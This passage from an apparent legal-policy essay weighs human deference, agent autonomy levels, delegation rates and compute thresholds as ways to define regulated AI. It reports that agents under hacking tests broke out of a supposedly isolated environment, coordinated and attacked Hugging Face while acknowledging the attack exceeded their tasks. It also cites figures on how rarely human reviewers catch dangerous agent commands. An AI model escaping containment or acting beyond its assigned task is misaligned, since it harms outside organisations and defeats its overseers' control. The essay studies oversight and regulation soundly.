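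- 48.8% when an AI system had flagged it and participants learned that half of its flags were false alarms.

The experiment suggests that a radiologist who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong faces a much greater risk of losing in court. Its participants were members of the public who read a short description, not jurors who had heard evidence and deliberated. It also measured how they judged radiologists, not how radiologists behave. But a radiologist who knows these results has an obvious reason to order another scan when the AI flags something, even if she sees nothing wrong.

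Utah's draft could add to this pressure. It would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong output met the standard of care, provided the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. Using or not using AI would not by itself count as negligence, so the draft doesn't directly punish a doctor who disagrees with a system. But a doctor who rejected good advice might face a less sympathetic jury than one who followed bad advice and had some protection from the presumption.

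The protection doesn't extend to hospitals or developers. If a system acts before a clinician reviews it, the draft would treat each party that controls it as a health care provider, and a patient could recover full damages from any one of them. This is consistent with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work*, which aims to place responsibility "where the real decision was made." The provision also gives companies a reason to keep a clinician in charge in name only, which makes the rule about overworked reviewers more important.

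Liability makes deference harder to use as a legal test. Suppose an AI system flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and she orders further tests for 40 of the patients. After a colleague loses a lawsuit for ignoring a flag, she orders them for 80 out of 100 such patients. The software hasn't changed, but a law that applied when people followed a tool in at least half of disagreements would now cover it. A regulator might blame the tool's design for deference that the courts had caused. Recordkeeping could also increase deference, because a patient's lawyer could use the same logs as the regulator to see when a doctor overruled the tool.

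In a second experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, but only 53% sided against one who had also read it beforehand. Having radiologists record their view before seeing the AI's output could therefore help protect them in court and give regulators the data they need to measure deference, though hospitals would have to pay for the extra reading.

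Better information about false alarms could also reduce the pressure to follow AI, since such information removed the AI's effect on participants in the first experiment. The patient's lawyer has no reason to mention false alarms, so the radiologist needs the figures herself. After December 28, certified health record software will no longer have to provide performance information about predictive tools, but Utah's draft would require hospitals to obtain it before using a tool.

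## AI agents and harms in which nobody defers

Companies now delegate many tasks, including prescription renewals, to AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions instead of only giving advice. An agent might search files, run code, send emails or pay invoices. Delegating a task gives the agent authority to act without a person approving each action, so there may be no human decision for it to influence, as in the later phases of Utah's pilot.

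Suppose the retail chain replaces its scoring tool with an agent that reads job applications and emails rejections. The chain could run the agent in three ways:

- a recruiter sees each rejection and clicks to send it (an approved action);
- rejections wait in a queue for an hour, then go out unless a recruiter stops them (a supervised action);
- rejections go out immediately, and nobody considers them (an unattended action).

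Deference still makes sense for approved actions, and the chain could measure it with a planted-error test.

Supervised actions are harder to classify. The recruiter is deferring if she opens a rejection and lets it go out because the agent proposed it, but if she is in a meeting when the hour runs out, she hasn't decided anything. The applicant gets the same email either way, and the chain can tell which happened only if its software records what she opened.

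### Is unattended action complete deference?

Defenders of a deference test can reply that an unattended agent receives complete deference. The chain agreed in advance to every rejection, so its override rate is zero. It would be odd for a law to cover a recruiter who follows the agent 95% of the time but not a chain that has no recruiter. Existing laws already take this approach, since Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions and California's rules cover tools that replace human decision-making.

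This reply works for job applicants because someone had to accept or reject each of them, and the agent did it in place of a recruiter. An investigator could estimate what difference the agent made by asking recruiters to judge a sample of the same applications.

Defining regulated AI by human deference doesn't work for harms that don't result from a decision about an individual. Suppose an AI agent checking an applicant's work history guesses a password, enters a former employer's personnel database and corrupts it. The former employer is harmed, but the hiring process never involved a decision about that company. No recruiter would otherwise have considered whether to break in, so there is no human judgment to compare with the agent's action.

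The test would cover almost all software if the chain deferred merely by switching the agent on, as a defender could argue it did. In that sense, a shop owner defers to a thermostat. An agent that sorts photographs and one that moves money would both score 100%, so a legislature could no longer use the test to choose between them.

In a far more serious break-in in July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. In their recorded reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

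A deference test would miss the break-in however low a legislature set the threshold, because nobody at OpenAI was following the agents' advice and Hugging Face was not the subject of a decision such as whether to approve a job or loan application.

### Levels of autonomy

Legislators could instead ask how much an agent does without a person. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), researchers measure autonomy by the agent's task performance, its role toward the user, or the user's role toward it. Of these, the user's role is closest to the criteria in existing role-based laws.

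Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design choice, separate from capability, because a developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before each step. The list below gives their five levels and what a law could measure at each.

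| Level and user's role | What the user does | What a law could measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help on request | Deference to suggestions |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Mostly deference |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Deference to plans, delegation of steps |
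| 4. Approver | Signs off on consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck | Deference on those actions, delegation of the rest |
| 5. Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off | Delegation |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these five levels to help companies sort their own agents by risk. It traces such scales back to one with ten levels for operating undersea equipment remotely. It also cites the levels of driving automation as evidence that regulation can rely on such a scale. Schuett recommends those levels for a law on self-driving cars.

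The approver level is the most awkward for a legislature because a person approves some of the agent's actions and the agent takes others on its own. The chain's agent might need permission to offer someone a job but not to reject anyone. Whether a person approves the "consequential" actions then depends on who wrote the list of actions that need approval. Feng and colleagues also warn that agents may not reliably recognize which actions are consequential, and that users may approve them without thinking.

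Feng and colleagues suggest that full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. OpenAI thought it had such an environment. A law that exempted closed environments would therefore need to require evidence that they are closed.

They also propose "autonomy certificates." An outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the model, the tools or the environment. A legislature could use the certified level to decide which agents a law covers, for instance by imposing duties at level 4, and developers would know before a sale whether the law applied to them.

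The test they sketch for assigning levels needs more work, though. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if it reaches a required success rate. If it fails, testers add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds. The test therefore partly measures competence, so an agent that never asks permission but completes only 40% of its tasks could receive a lower level than a better agent with the same freedom. Poor performance should not earn lighter duties for an agent that nobody controls.

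A certificate also describes how the developer built the agent, while users often change the settings.

### How often people let agents act alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people let Claude Code, the company's programming agent, run without any approvals. People who had used it fewer than 50 times did so in about 20% of sessions. Those who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%.

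Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work an agent does between a user's instruction and its next stop.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to supervising them. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Not every interruption was a safety check, since 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

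The same study looked at almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people were least involved where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. These figures are upper limits on visible involvement, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded a person's involvement when there was none. But some companies may have reviewed the results later, out of Anthropic's view.

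Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. A certificate based on Claude Code's original settings, which required approval of each action, would have described those sessions wrongly.

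The 97% figure, like any agreement rate, doesn't prove that people were careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless. To find out whether people would catch a dangerous request, Anthropic had an outside firm run a planted-error test with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

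An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began making this check the default for individual and team subscribers, in place of human approval.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agents can safely work for longer without interruption. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people might be more careful with their own code. But real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the automated check. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own settings and may have differed in other ways.

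These results are a problem for a law that exempts agents whose users approve every action, because a company would have to choose the worse safeguard to qualify. In the test, the human reviewers let through 910 dangerous commands, and the automated check let through 116. Anthropic argues that lawmakers shouldn't require approval of every action, and should ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. The company's data support this position, though it also serves the company's interests.

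The argument doesn't justify removing people altogether. An automated check could miss the same errors as the agent, especially if the same company built both. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Measuring delegation

Delegation is easier to measure than deference because an investigator doesn't have to estimate what a person would have decided without the system. She mostly needs a log of what the agent did and whether anyone approved it.

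The simplest measure is the share of actions that nobody approved. Suppose the chain's agent takes 1,000 actions a day. It reads or drafts documents 920 times, sends 50 rejection emails and makes 30 payments for applicants' travel. A recruiter approves 20 of the payments and nothing else, so the share without approval is 98%. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most of the unapproved actions only involve reading or drafting.

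A better measure would count only consequential actions, such as those that affect outsiders and are hard to reverse. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Whether an action can be reversed also depends partly on the sequence. Copying a customer list into a temporary folder is easy to undo until the agent uploads the folder to a public website. Anthropic had to judge its outside customers' actions one at a time, so it could have missed harm that built up over several steps.

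A supervisor also needs enough time to intervene. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 540 actions in 45 minutes. A supervisor who needs 10 seconds to understand each action would need 90 minutes to review them all.

A regulator could combine approval, reversibility and time in one figure:

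$$\text{delegation rate} = \frac{\text{consequential actions that nobody approved or had time to stop}}{\text{all consequential actions}}$$

The chain's agent takes 80 consequential actions a day. If the 50 emails wait for an hour and a recruiter checks the queue every half hour, she has a chance to stop them all, so only the 10 unapproved payments count and the delegation rate is 12.5%. If she checks the queue once a day, almost all the emails go out before she sees them, and the rate rises to nearly 75%. The software is identical in both cases, so the deployer would have to calculate the rate. Anthropic couldn't, because it has no reliable way to link an outside customer's separate requests into sessions.

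The delegation rate shows whether someone could have stopped an action, but not whether she would have. Regulators would still need to plant errors to find that out. Utah's draft deals with a similar problem in clinical AI by not counting reviews from people too busy to judge each output.

The more serious limitation is that someone has to know in advance which actions are consequential. OpenAI believed its agents were running in an isolated environment, so it might have recorded their actions as harmless until the agents got out. A measure of delegation would have shown that nobody was approving the actions, but probably not that they threatened another company.

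### Laws based on training compute

Some laws avoid this problem by covering powerful models regardless of what anyone expects them to do. They define a powerful model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk," and the developer must also:

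- test the model, including with simulated attacks;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and misuse.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Colorado's presumption of material influence is also rebuttable, but a developer knows its training compute much better than an employer knows why a recruiter agreed with a score.

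California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The law therefore applies to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tuned with another 2 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. A developer with more than \$500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

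Human involvement still matters in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which treats its absence as part of the danger. The definition requires a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than \$1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a cyberattack by a model "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and a model evading the control of its developer or user. California's rules on automated decisions also consider human involvement, but as a reason not to regulate a tool. SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful," so a court might have to decide whether someone who approves nearly every command is supervising an agent.

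Training compute is a practical trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is a poor measure of how much authority people give a model. A model used to answer trivia questions has the same training compute as a copy given the passwords to a payment system, and running a thousand copies doesn't raise the figure. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that uses 10²⁴ operations to turn a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ into a hacking agent has used a thirtieth of the original compute, so it would normally not count as the developer of a new model.

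Small models can also be dangerous. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill partly because its focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security," according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

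Thresholds also become outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the EU's figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon exceed it. The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary, but had not committed to doing so. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It has to consider three criteria on which a deference test would do badly: whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how complicated this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

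### The break-in under these laws

SB 53 covers large developers such as OpenAI, but KQED reports that it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Developers have to report "critical safety incidents," most of which involve injury, death or catastrophic harm. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion looks narrower in the text of the act. It applies only to incidents in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior." The state could argue that the exclusion didn't apply because OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, but it would also have to show that deception had materially increased catastrophic risk.

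The compute threshold worked here because it brought the company under the law. But the reporting duty had a gap, which the legislature could close by requiring developers to report any unauthorized access to another organization's systems, however small the damage.

The EU rules have a different problem because they apply to models that a developer places on the market. The Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as those essential to providing a service to others, but one of the models in the break-in was an unreleased version still being tested. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such testing, and some argue that a research exemption excludes it. SB 53 is clearer because it expressly covers internal use.

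The Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties did not delay these rules, according to the National Law Review. As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin this month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

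California has meanwhile turned to older law. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and misled people about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The nuisance claim doesn't require the state to define AI or measure deference, but the state could bring it only after something had gone wrong.

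*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard that also starts from responsibility. It would sort AI by how risky it is and whether a person or organization can answer for it, much as medieval English law distinguished owned dogs from wild animals. A hospital's system for prioritizing emergency patients is like a dangerous dog with an owner, so the hospital can be liable, while a high-risk system that nobody controls is like a wolf.

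Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf scenario, but it seems closer to a dangerous dog that slipped its leash, since the company running the agents is known. The proposal handles that case well because OpenAI would be responsible even though nobody there chose the target. It is less useful for deciding who must take precautions, because a company may not discover that it has lost control of an agent until the agent has harmed someone.
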